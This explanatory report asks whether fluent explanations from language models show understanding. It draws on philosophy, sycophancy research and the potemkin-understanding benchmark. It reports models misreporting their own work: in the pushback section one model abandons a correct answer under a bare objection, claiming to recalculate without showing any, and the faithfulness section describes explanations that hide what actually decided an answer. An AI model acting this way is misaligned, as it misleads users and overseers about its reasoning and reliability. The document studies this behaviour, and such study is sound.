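# Do fluent explanations from language models show robust understanding?

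## What the question means and how language models produce explanations

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems use these models to explain scientific concepts, mathematical proofs and their own answers in clear, confident prose. When a person explains something well, listeners usually conclude that the person understands it. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether the same conclusion holds for a model. This matters in practice because people deciding whether to rely on a model's answer often have little besides the explanation to judge it by.

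*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models define concepts with how well they use them. In its first example, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked for text in that scheme, it supplied words that did not rhyme. When asked about those words, it correctly said that they did not rhyme. This combination is odd because a person who can state the rule and tell that a line breaks it can normally fix the line.

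GPT-4o's first answer was a fluent explanation. A fluent explanation is a clear, well-formed and plausible account of a concept, an answer or a decision, but it can still be wrong.

### Why a good explanation is evidence in a person

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that people have long taken the capacity to explain fluently as a sign of understanding. In the account given by Queloz and Beckmann in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), people mostly want to know whether a pilot or a doctor will cope with a case unlike the previous ones. A track record is slow to collect and covers mainly routine conditions, so people probe for understanding instead. For example, a novice driver may know only that a red temperature gauge means pulling over, while a mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid and that a faulty thermostat can stop it circulating.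 Both will stop the car, but someone who spends a minute asking them why the engine overheats will be able to tell them apart and will know which one to call when the fault is new.

The probe works because it is hard for a person to keep explaining a subject well, and to answer "what if" questions about it, without some mental model of how its parts connect. Mancoridis and colleagues add that people could in principle misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but in practice do so in a few structured ones. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write haikus that are wrong in the same way. A correct definition therefore rules out most of the mistakes that people actually make. Exams can use a few dozen questions in place of thousands because examiners know roughly how students go wrong.

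The inference is fallible even for people. Students pass exams by rote, and Queloz and Beckmann remark that some people who understand a subject very well give incomprehensible lectures. The inference also assumes, as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out, that the same understanding underlies explaining, applying and predicting, so that success or failure at any of them is evidence about the others. That is a fair assumption about a mechanic. But a language model combines the output of many internal mechanisms into a single answer, and it is much less obvious that the mechanisms that produce a good definition are also used when the model writes a verse.

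Training gives a further reason for doubt. A model's training text contains a vast number of human explanations, and the definition of a common rhyme scheme must appear in it many times in nearly the same words. That definition may well be the easiest thing about ABAB for a text predictor to get right. If models also misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, a model that misunderstands a concept can correctly answer a question that any confused person would get wrong.

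This makes a fluent explanation weaker evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding is absent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Queloz and Beckmann discuss, has argued that a model must capture the reality behind a text to predict it well enough. To predict who committed the murder at the end of a detective story, for example, it has to keep track of the facts, the lies and the motives. Queloz and Beckmann expect systems trained only for accurate prediction to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to put into a few principles. On that view, a model could also understand more than its explanations convey. Knowing how models learn is not enough to tell which of these possibilities holds for a given model and concept.

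### How a model comes to explain

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of language models in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. Whenever it makes an inaccurate prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, can continue a textbook passage in the same style but has not been trained specifically to answer questions.

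Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers may first train it further on chosen examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on the preferences of people who judge the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it is based on an objective check, such as whether code works or a mathematical result is correct.

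A human judge can reward an explanation for being clear, but a judge who does not know the subject cannot tell a clear correct account from a clear wrong one. A reward based on an automatic check of a final number does not depend on the accompanying explanation. With a formal proof, however, the software checks the reasoning itself. Neither kind of reward, in its basic form, involves comparing the explanation with the computation that produced the answer.

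Human feedback explains at most part of models' readiness to agree with users, even though people tend to like agreement. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured 741 saved versions of models from 30 open training lineages. In most lineages, models already yielded to users before post-training, which then increased this tendency in some and reduced it in others.

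Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Developers often call it a chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues print a riddle with two responses adapted from real ones. The riddle describes something dark as night in the morning light, which lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a reasoning trace answered "sugar cube" and defended this line by line. Its explanation was that a sugar cube is white but appears dark once it is in dark coffee, that people store it in a high cupboard and then crush it, and that it stays dry until it goes into the drink. A system with a trace considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly answering "coffee bean". The sugar-cube response is a fluent explanation of a wrong answer, and nothing in its tone shows that it is wrong. The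 trace that led to the correct answer also contains a mistake, the idea that a candle gets "ground down" as it burns.

### A working definition of robust understanding

In this report, a model has robust understanding of a subject if its judgments about it stay correct on new inputs, change in response to good evidence, and don't change when someone merely objects. Researchers can test this by examining how the model handles new inputs, feedback and uncertainty. Some other senses of "understanding" involve conscious experience, which none of the experiments in this field measures.

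New inputs come first because a model may have seen familiar ones, along with their answers, in training. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it now receives. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the examples of a medical model moved to a different hospital and a language model that encounters new laws. Sometimes the correct answers also change, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls concept shift. For example, if a legislature changes a tax rate after a model's training ends, the old answer becomes wrong. A model can understand the tax without knowing the new rate, but it should apply that rate correctly once given it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that language models are often brittle under such shifts and have trouble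 even with questions that contain simple changes absent from the training data.

Experimenters can produce a small shift on purpose with a perturbation, a controlled change to a test question that either preserves the correct answer or changes it in a known way. In the rhyming task, changing the subject of the verse from the sea to winter leaves the required rhyme pattern the same, while asking for ABBA instead of ABAB changes it. A model that follows the rule should keep the same pattern when only the subject changes and switch to ABBA when asked.

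The feedback test examines how a model responds to pushback, which is a user's objection to its answer. The objection may include a rival answer or an argument, or it may be as simple as "Are you sure?" In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose that a model should revise its answer when given credible new information or a compelling argument, and should give a bare assertion no more weight than it deserves. They judge a revision by the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim is sometimes true.

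A model capitulates when it gives up a correct answer under pushback that contains no good reason to do so. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The model had to track two counters through 54 rounds of arithmetic and judge the result against a threshold. It worked through the rounds and reached the correct answer. A user then said they were fairly confident in the opposite answer. The model said it was recalculating, showed no work, and gave a new, wrong value. Huang and Zhang also ran a matched control, the same conversation with only the user's remark removed, and the model kept its correct answer.

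The definition requires a model to change its answer when it should, as well as to hold firm. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggestion that conflicted with their first answer. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so the adoption rates are not error rates. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Much of what makes Opus 5 appear steadfast also keeps it from accepting correction.

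How far a model should shift towards a user's answer depends on how sure it had reason to be of its own. A model evenly split between two answers might reasonably lean towards the user's, while one that has just computed the result has much less reason to. The third test therefore concerns uncertainty, and its main measure is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence is well calibrated at that level if about eighty are right. If only fifty are right, its stated confidence misleads anyone who relies on it, however good its explanations sound.

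### Correct, faithful and usable explanations

Disputes about whether models "can explain" often conflate three properties of an explanation: whether it is correct about its subject, whether it describes how the model reached its answer, and whether the model can act on it. GPT-4o's account of ABAB was correct, but the model could not act on it. The defence of the sugar cube is incorrect.

The second property is called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but explains the decision by citing low income. The income may be low, and a loan officer might find the reason sensible, but the explanation is unfaithful. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how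 understandable an explanation appears to its users, and from utility, which is whether it helps them reach their goals. Fluency makes an explanation more plausible but doesn't ensure that it is faithful.

The two can separate in a language model because, when a user asks "why?", the model generates the explanation as further text, with its earlier answer now part of the input. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calls the content of such an explanation "a domain-level story, not a mechanism-level trace". The paper does not consider this a special defect, since people cannot inspect the workings of their own brains either when they justify a decision, and it holds that such a story can still be correct about the subject. This seems right for a student who wants to know why ice floats, since how the model arrived at the physics hardly matters to the student. It is a poor defence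 in the loan case, where the applicant wants to know what decided the outcome.

A model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, but *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that this is not enough to make the trace a faithful explanation. A trace can present a valid path to a solution and leave out factors that affected the model's final answer. A trace may also faithfully record the mistake that led to a wrong answer, and an engineer looking for the fault would learn more from it than from a polished derivation.

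An explanation can therefore do well on one of these properties and badly on another, so an experiment that tests one does not settle the others. The evidence on robust understanding is also uneven. As of December 2026, language models prove open conjectures in mathematics, yet some still abandon a correct answer, even one they have just worked out step by step, because a user disagrees. These results sometimes come from different models, or from models allowed different amounts of reasoning, but it is far from clear that this explains the whole contrast.

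## Philosophical arguments about whether good explanations show understanding

Some philosophers argue that no answer from a machine, however good, could show that it understands. Others argue that language models lack something they would need to pass particular tests. Experiments can count for or against this second kind of claim.

An example helps compare these arguments. Suppose someone asks a model why a full glass of water doesn't overflow when the ice cube floating in it melts. The model answers that floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, and that the meltwater, which has the same weight, fills that space. This is correct, and many textbooks contain a similar explanation. The questioner then asks about a floating cube with a steel bolt frozen inside. While the cube floats, it also pushes aside enough water to support the bolt. Once the ice melts, the bolt sinks and pushes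 aside only its own small volume, so the water level falls. If the glass holds very salty water and the cube is plain ice, the glass overflows, because fresh meltwater takes up more room than the same weight of salt water.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, brains, and programs* in response to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they will say no, although the story doesn't say so. The programs could give the same kind of answer, and some researchers took this to mean that they literally understood the stories.

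Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts, which he can't read, and a set of English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes symbols back, and the rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument runs as follows:

1. Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do.
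2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding, he would understand Chinese.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. He still thought some machines can understand, because he regarded brains as machines whose physical make-up produces understanding.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But it doesn't follow that nothing in him understands. Many processes in a person's head do things that the person can't do deliberately or describe. Searle mostly finds it absurd that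 understanding Chinese could be one of those things, and he gives no independent reason to rule it out.

The systems reply draws on functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of. If some state of the system leads from the burned hamburger to the right answers about the man's dinner, his mood and his bill, a functionalist thinks understanding requires nothing more. Searle objected that a stomach also processes information at some level of description, so stomachs would understand too. A functionalist can answer that nothing in a stomach plays that causal role. Other critics of Searle described in the same entry accept that the room might lack consciousness but deny that understanding requires it.

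Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. If they stay perfect when the questions are new and the questioner objects, the room has robust understanding in the working sense defined earlier, and Searle is denying it something else. He granted that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would stop doing so on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. We already know that language models are programs, so no test score could change the mind of someone who accepts his argument.

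### Words without the world

Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is the question of how symbols get their meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes his illustration, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more unknown words. Harnad argues that a symbol defined only by other symbols means nothing to the system that uses it, and that a purely symbolic program can define its symbols only in this way. If so, the program's symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) compares them to the words in a book, which mean something only to its readers.

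Harnad thought the problem could be solved by tying a basic set of symbols to sensory representations that let a system tell objects apart and classify them, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains. The system could then build the rest of its vocabulary by combining those symbols. Searle had rejected a similar idea, arguing that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, some of them from a camera. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's target was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols and rules, while Searle's argument also covers neural networks such as language models.

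*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's problem ill-posed because it starts from early AI's assumption that a mind is a symbol system. However, a version of the problem remains for any model that has learned only from text, whether it stores words as symbols or as lists of numbers. It is also hard to test in writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tries to do so with prompts built around an invented word, "kluben". Working out a sensible meaning for "kluben" is useful, but the model does it using other words, and Harnad thought symbols were enough for that part of the task.

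Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed a related argument directly at language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand is to recover i from e. What speakers communicate usually concerns something outside language, such as a window they want someone to open. The argument is then short:

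1. A model trained only to predict text receives the expressions and never what the speakers meant by them.
2. A system can't learn how two things are related from examples of only one of them.
3. Such a model therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it sees.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help, because it doesn't know what any of the words refer to.

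Bender and Koller, unlike Searle, predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". In one of their examples, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six and ten, among other things, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. That claim was wrong. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and also trained to predict text, performed well on two-digit addition.

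The weak point in Bender and Koller's argument is the claim that text contains only one side of the relation. They argued that a model trained only on Java programs couldn't learn what the programs do, but they also discussed the objection that public code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a given input. They conceded that a learner could pick up some meaning from these tests if its developers equipped it to recognise them. Ordinary text is full of similar records of what people asked for, what they got and why it was wrong. A good enough model could predict such text better by working out how the request, the result and the complaint are connected. Ilya Sutskever makes the same point with his detective-story argument.

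The argument also covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller exempt models that learn from additional signals about meaning. Developers now reward models for code that runs and for answers that people prefer, so current assistants fall outside the first premise. The octopus thought experiment doesn't address whether those rewards connect words to the world well enough for understanding.

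The argument is also somewhat at risk of becoming immune to evidence. Bender and Koller acknowledge that accurate translation by a model trained only on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict them, but they suggest concluding that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they treat every task a model masters as one that didn't require understanding, their conclusion is no longer a prediction about what models can do.

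Bender and colleagues gave this line of thought its slogan in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model strings words together according to how they combined in its training text, without reference to meaning. If so, the reader supplies the meaning of its output. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a cruder version, in which models merely reproduce their training data. That version is false. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study in which most of GPT-2's sequences of five or more words did not appear in its training text. New wording doesn't refute the original version, though, since a system can recombine phrases without tracking what they are about. A better test is whether the answer changes when the facts change and most of the wording stays the same, as in the bolt example.

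*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. This argument doesn't depend on predictions about how models will perform. One reply is that a model can borrow meaning by deferring to how people use words. Another is that a word's meaning is its role among other concepts, which a model might capture. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both replies, but they hold that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from these outputs. On their view, a student could learn why the glass doesn't overflow from an explanation that has no literal meaning.

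### Judging a system by how well its behaviour can be predicted

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) states the resulting test that the better we can predict what a system does by treating it as holding a certain belief, the more it has that belief. We can apply the same test to understanding. If GPT-4o understood the ABAB rhyme scheme, we would expect it to rhyme in the right places. It didn't, so crediting it with understanding was at least partly a mistake, however well it defined the scheme.

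*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that people instinctively attribute mental states to anything that converses with them, and that they are wrong to do so with language models. The instinct is unreliable. Mahowald and colleagues note that people attributed intelligence even to Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. But Dennett's criterion is successful prediction, and a strong impression of talking to someone doesn't meet it. Eliza fails that test as soon as questions require knowledge.

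*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that changing the prompt easily changes a model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. For example, a model might correctly explain to a physics student why ships float, but give a wrong explanation in a conversation about a fairy-tale ship. The transcript may not show whether the model has lost the belief or is playing along.

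Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, in a 2023 review of the debate, allowed for distinct modes of understanding with different strengths and limits. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they characterise understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, which are internal models of external things and of oneself. Queloz and Beckmann quote their view that AI systems' brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and weak generalisation, is a key sign that understanding is missing. The idea of different modes is helpful when a system predicts something well by means that no person could follow, but it can also be used to excuse any failure. If we say that a model that fails the bolt question merely understands floating "in its own way", we can no longer use the word "understands" to predict what the model will do. Anyone who proposes a distinct mode of understanding therefore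 has to explain which new cases it covers.

### Good at language and good at thinking

Mahowald and colleagues draw on neuroscience to separate formal linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Language model researchers cite this distinction more often than any other. Functional competence includes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think.

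Some people with global aphasia, which destroys almost all of their language, can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about cause and effect. Brain scans also show a network of regions that responds to sentences but not to logic problems or computer code. Mahowald and colleagues therefore call it a fallacy to assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. They give the example of some language models that could recognise the form of a sentence like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but, when told that the syntax had improved, had trouble inferring that the semantics had too.

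In the 2024 version of their paper, they judged models' formal competence in English close to human level but their functional competence patchy. GPT-4, for example, still failed at arithmetic with large numbers. They did not claim functional competence was out of reach, and much of the gap has since closed. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, credit intensive post-training with marked improvements in reasoning, though they still saw a clear gap. By late 2026, models could prove open conjectures, so the older arithmetic failures are no longer evidence about the best systems.

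The distinction has held up better than the size of the gap. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 2, an openly released model, passed 80% accuracy on all 67 grammatical phenomena in a standard test within its first 25 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training. It needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on stories in which a character has a false belief, and its performance on those stories remained erratic. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) studied determiners, words such as "a" and "the". Models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears did not show the knowledge that English-speaking children have by the age of two or three. Only some models trained on far more text showed it, and models that predicted the right determiner well did not always use it well in conversation.

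Hanna and colleagues also looked for the division between formal and functional skills inside five models. For each of ten tasks, they found a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task when everything else is disabled. Formal circuits overlapped little with functional ones, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no equivalent of the brain's single language network. When used for a different task, a circuit did better if that task was of the same kind as its own. These results partly support the division, so we can't assume that good grammar and good reasoning rely on the same parts of a model.

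### Grasping connections and knowing how

Epistemologists, who study knowledge, have tried to say what a person gains by understanding something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with knowing a fact, which can be easy and isolated. For example, someone can know that it is raining by looking up, without knowing anything about why. Catherine Elgin argued influentially that the great achievements of science and art often aim at understanding more than at knowledge. Many philosophers now describe understanding as a grasp of how things are connected.

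In *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, Grimm (2014) argues that someone who moves from knowing that the coffee spilled to understanding why grasps a real connection in the world, such as the spill's dependence on a knee that jolted the table. A person who grasps this dependence can also say what would have happened if the cup had been empty or the table heavier. "What if" questions, like those about the bolt and the salt water, are therefore a good test of understanding.

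According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers hold that the connections are logical or probabilistic relations among the statements a person accepts, rather than relations in the world. A model that learned physics from text could plausibly grasp relations of this kind, such as how statements about floating support one another. If understanding requires contact with floating itself, it is less clear that text is enough, and Harnad's problem applies again. One compromise treats the statements as a map, which a person can use to grasp how streets are laid out without walking them.

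Philosophers have also warned against judging understanding by how an explanation feels. Carl Hempel observed that a bad explanation can resolve someone's puzzlement, and the encyclopedia gives conspiracy theories as an example. The warning applies to the listener as much as to the explainer. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* raises a similar concern that models' explanations can have all the marks of expertise without the competence.

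Gilbert Ryle's 1949 distinction between knowing that and knowing how suggests what that missing competence might be. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) summarises his position that the ability to do something can't be defined as knowledge of facts. Knowing that floating objects displace their own weight is different from being able to work out the level in an unfamiliar glass. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) applies Ryle's example of a child reciting the multiplication table to language models. The paper says the models have genuine intellectual powers, but that the real question is whether they are doing more than the child. One could reply that knowing how to do something is just knowing that a particular method works. But a child may know that a method works and still be unable to carry it out, and a recitation test won't reveal that inability.

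The philosopher Robert Brandom takes the simpler view that understanding is practical mastery. Queloz and Beckmann instead define it as having an internal model of how the parts of a subject fit together, because two people with the same record of success can differ in how they will handle the next case.

### Which disputes experiments can settle

The ice questions show how differently these views connect to evidence.

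| View | What tests with the ice questions should find | Can written answers settle whether a model understands in this sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's Chinese Room | A program could get every question right and understand nothing | No |
| Harnad's grounding problem | A model could answer correctly though nothing links its word "ice" to ice | No |
| Bender and Koller's octopus | A model trained only on text will fail once the case is unfamiliar enough | Only in part: success refutes the prediction, not the definition of meaning |
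| "Stochastic parrots" | The model will often repeat that the level stays the same, despite the bolt or the salt | Largely |
| Dennett's intentional stance | If the model understands floating, assuming so will predict its answers about the bolt and the salt | Yes |
| Formal and functional competence | All the answers will be fluent, whether or not they are correct | Yes, for each ability tested |
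| Grasp of connections | A model that understands will say that the level falls with the bolt and rises with the salt, and give the right reasons | They are strong evidence but not proof |
| Ryle's knowing how | A model may state the principle correctly and still misapply it | Yes, if it has to apply the principle |

Experiments on new inputs, objections and confidence are therefore much more relevant to the lower half of the table than to the upper half. Someone persuaded by Searle can accept every result and still deny that models understand. That person can also use the results to decide when to rely on a model, because Searle's argument is not about whether its next answer will be right.

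On the connections view, a model's answers don't prove understanding because it might have memorised them. Bender and Koller point out that an octopus without understanding would need to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with everything people might say. So success becomes more convincing as the questions become more varied and less like the training text. Research on a model's internal workings, such as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), looks for the connections directly and could in principle distinguish between two models with identical scores.

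Queloz and Beckmann suggest interpreting wrong answers by looking at whether the errors form a pattern. A student who believes that melting ice never changes the water level will get the bolt, the salt and every similar case wrong, and a teacher can fix all these errors by correcting that one belief. A model that gets the bolt right, the salt wrong, and the bolt wrong when the glass becomes a bucket shows no comparable belief to correct. Its good explanation of the plain ice cube gives little idea of which question it will miss next. Mancoridis and colleagues base their keystone framework, a way of choosing test questions, on the difference between these two kinds of error.

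## Experiments that compare explaining a concept with using it

Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how suggests a simple experiment in which a model defines a concept and then attempts a task that requires using it. The experimenter counts how often a correct definition comes with a failed task. In 2023, Peter West and colleagues ran a related experiment that started with use rather than explanation. They described a "generative AI paradox" in which models produced work that matched or surpassed people's, but did worse than people when questioned about such work. They tested people as well as models, which few later experiments did.

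### When a few questions can show understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a rule that sorts examples. X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the one correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold, so every interpretation in F_h except f* is a human misunderstanding.

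In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so f* accepts a table of payoffs only if the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell. Someone might think that "zero-sum" means there is always a winner and a loser, and would then accept a game in which the winner gains 3 and the loser loses 1. If this were the only mistake people made about zero-sum games, a teacher could test for understanding just by asking whether that game is zero-sum.

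A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. Here F_h is the set of ways humans might interpret a concept, and f* is the correct interpretation. Good exams consist of keystones, as far as examiners can manage it.

Models have their own set of possible interpretations, F_l. Suppose a model answers the winner-and-loser question correctly but says that a game is not zero-sum whenever the payoffs are in euros. No examiner would check for this, because no person makes that mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin story. The model agrees with f* on the whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere. They conclude that human exams are valid tests of models if F_l = F_h. This condition is stronger than necessary, because it would be enough for every misunderstanding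 in F_l to be one that people also have.

A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But the score no longer supports the inference that the model can do other things with the concept, which is usually the reason for setting an exam.

The framework gives no procedure for proving that a set of questions is a keystone. If a model passes the questions and then fails elsewhere, it may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does. Or the questions may not be a keystone, because people could also pass them without understanding the concept, for instance by memorising a definition.

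### The potemkin benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct, which is 211 out of 224. They then set three kinds of task:

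- **Classifying.** The model said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a majority of three psychologists decided whether each post showed a given bias.
- **Generating.** The model produced an instance under extra constraints. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
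- **Editing.** The model changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of questions about using a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

These three numbers are not on the same scale. A classifying question has two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about half of them right. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the classifying error rate so that guessing scores 1. The actual error rate is half of 0.55, or about 27.5%. Readers who mistake 0.55 for the actual rate will think the models did worse than chance. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, 0.55 would be the share of questions they guessed on, since about half of guesses are right. But nothing shows that the errors came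 from guessing.

Halving the other two rates would also be a mistake. The note to the paper's full results mentions doubling only for classifying, and doubling wouldn't fit GPT-4o's game-theory results. Each model wrote one example for each of the nine game-theory concepts, and GPT-4o's failure rate was 0.78, or seven out of nine. If that rate had been doubled, GPT-4o would have failed three and a half of them, which is impossible. So the models failed about 40% of the generating and editing tasks, and halving the rates to 20% would greatly understate their failures.

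The averages also hide very large differences between subjects. The table gives the actual share of wrong answers, from the best of the seven models to the worst.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 20–33% | 17–67% | 25–58% |
| Game theory | 9–27% | 22–100% | 31–51% |
| Psychological biases | 31–41% | 0–27% | 0–64% |

Psychologists found no errors when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, but the model disagreed with psychologists about 31% of the Reddit pairings. Judging from a few paragraphs whether a stranger shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of that 31% may be noise in the labels. DeepSeek-R1 got 9% of the game-theory classifications wrong and 41% of the psychological ones.

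The generating tasks in game theory have a different problem, which is that they can also test how well a model keeps track of constraints. One of them asked for a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse, and could also forbid repeating any number. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily fail this in a single attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed all nine tasks of this kind, but it isn't clear how many of those failures came from misunderstanding the concept and how many from losing track of the constraints.

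A human comparison group would help with both problems, but the benchmark has none. The group would consist of people who each defined a concept correctly and then attempted the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with examples picked to illustrate the point. Without a comparison group, the results are fairly strong evidence that these models often misapplied concepts they could define, but much weaker evidence that they did so in ways no person would. The framework depends on the second claim.

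The researchers tested whether a definition alone was too easy a keystone by also requiring several correct classifications, then checking whether the model answered ten further questions correctly. The longer keystones improved later performance only modestly. This makes it less likely that the gap is just due to memorised definitions, although getting all ten questions right is a demanding standard, since someone who is right 95% of the time will do so only about 60% of the time.

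No one seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on the models of late 2026. Its rates come from systems that developers have since replaced.

### Models that grade their own answers

A model that misapplies a concept might have a wrong but consistent idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false instances of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether each one was an instance. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time (0.22 after doubling). GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, 1.5%.

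Self-contradiction is a problem for the framework as well as for the models. An interpretation f gives each string one label. If a model generates a line as an example of a slant rhyme and then classifies that line as not a slant rhyme, it has given the same string two labels, so there is no single f to compare with f*.

These figures are also relevant to the bookkeeping problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every constrained game-theory task, but disagreed with their own unconstrained game-theory examples only 8% and 3% of the time. They may have been consistently wrong about game theory, but it seems at least as likely that they failed the constrained tasks because of the constraints.

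Another procedure started with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then graded both versions, and the researchers counted a potemkin each time it rejected its own answer or accepted the wrong version. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote another in which one person's father's grandfather and the other person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it.

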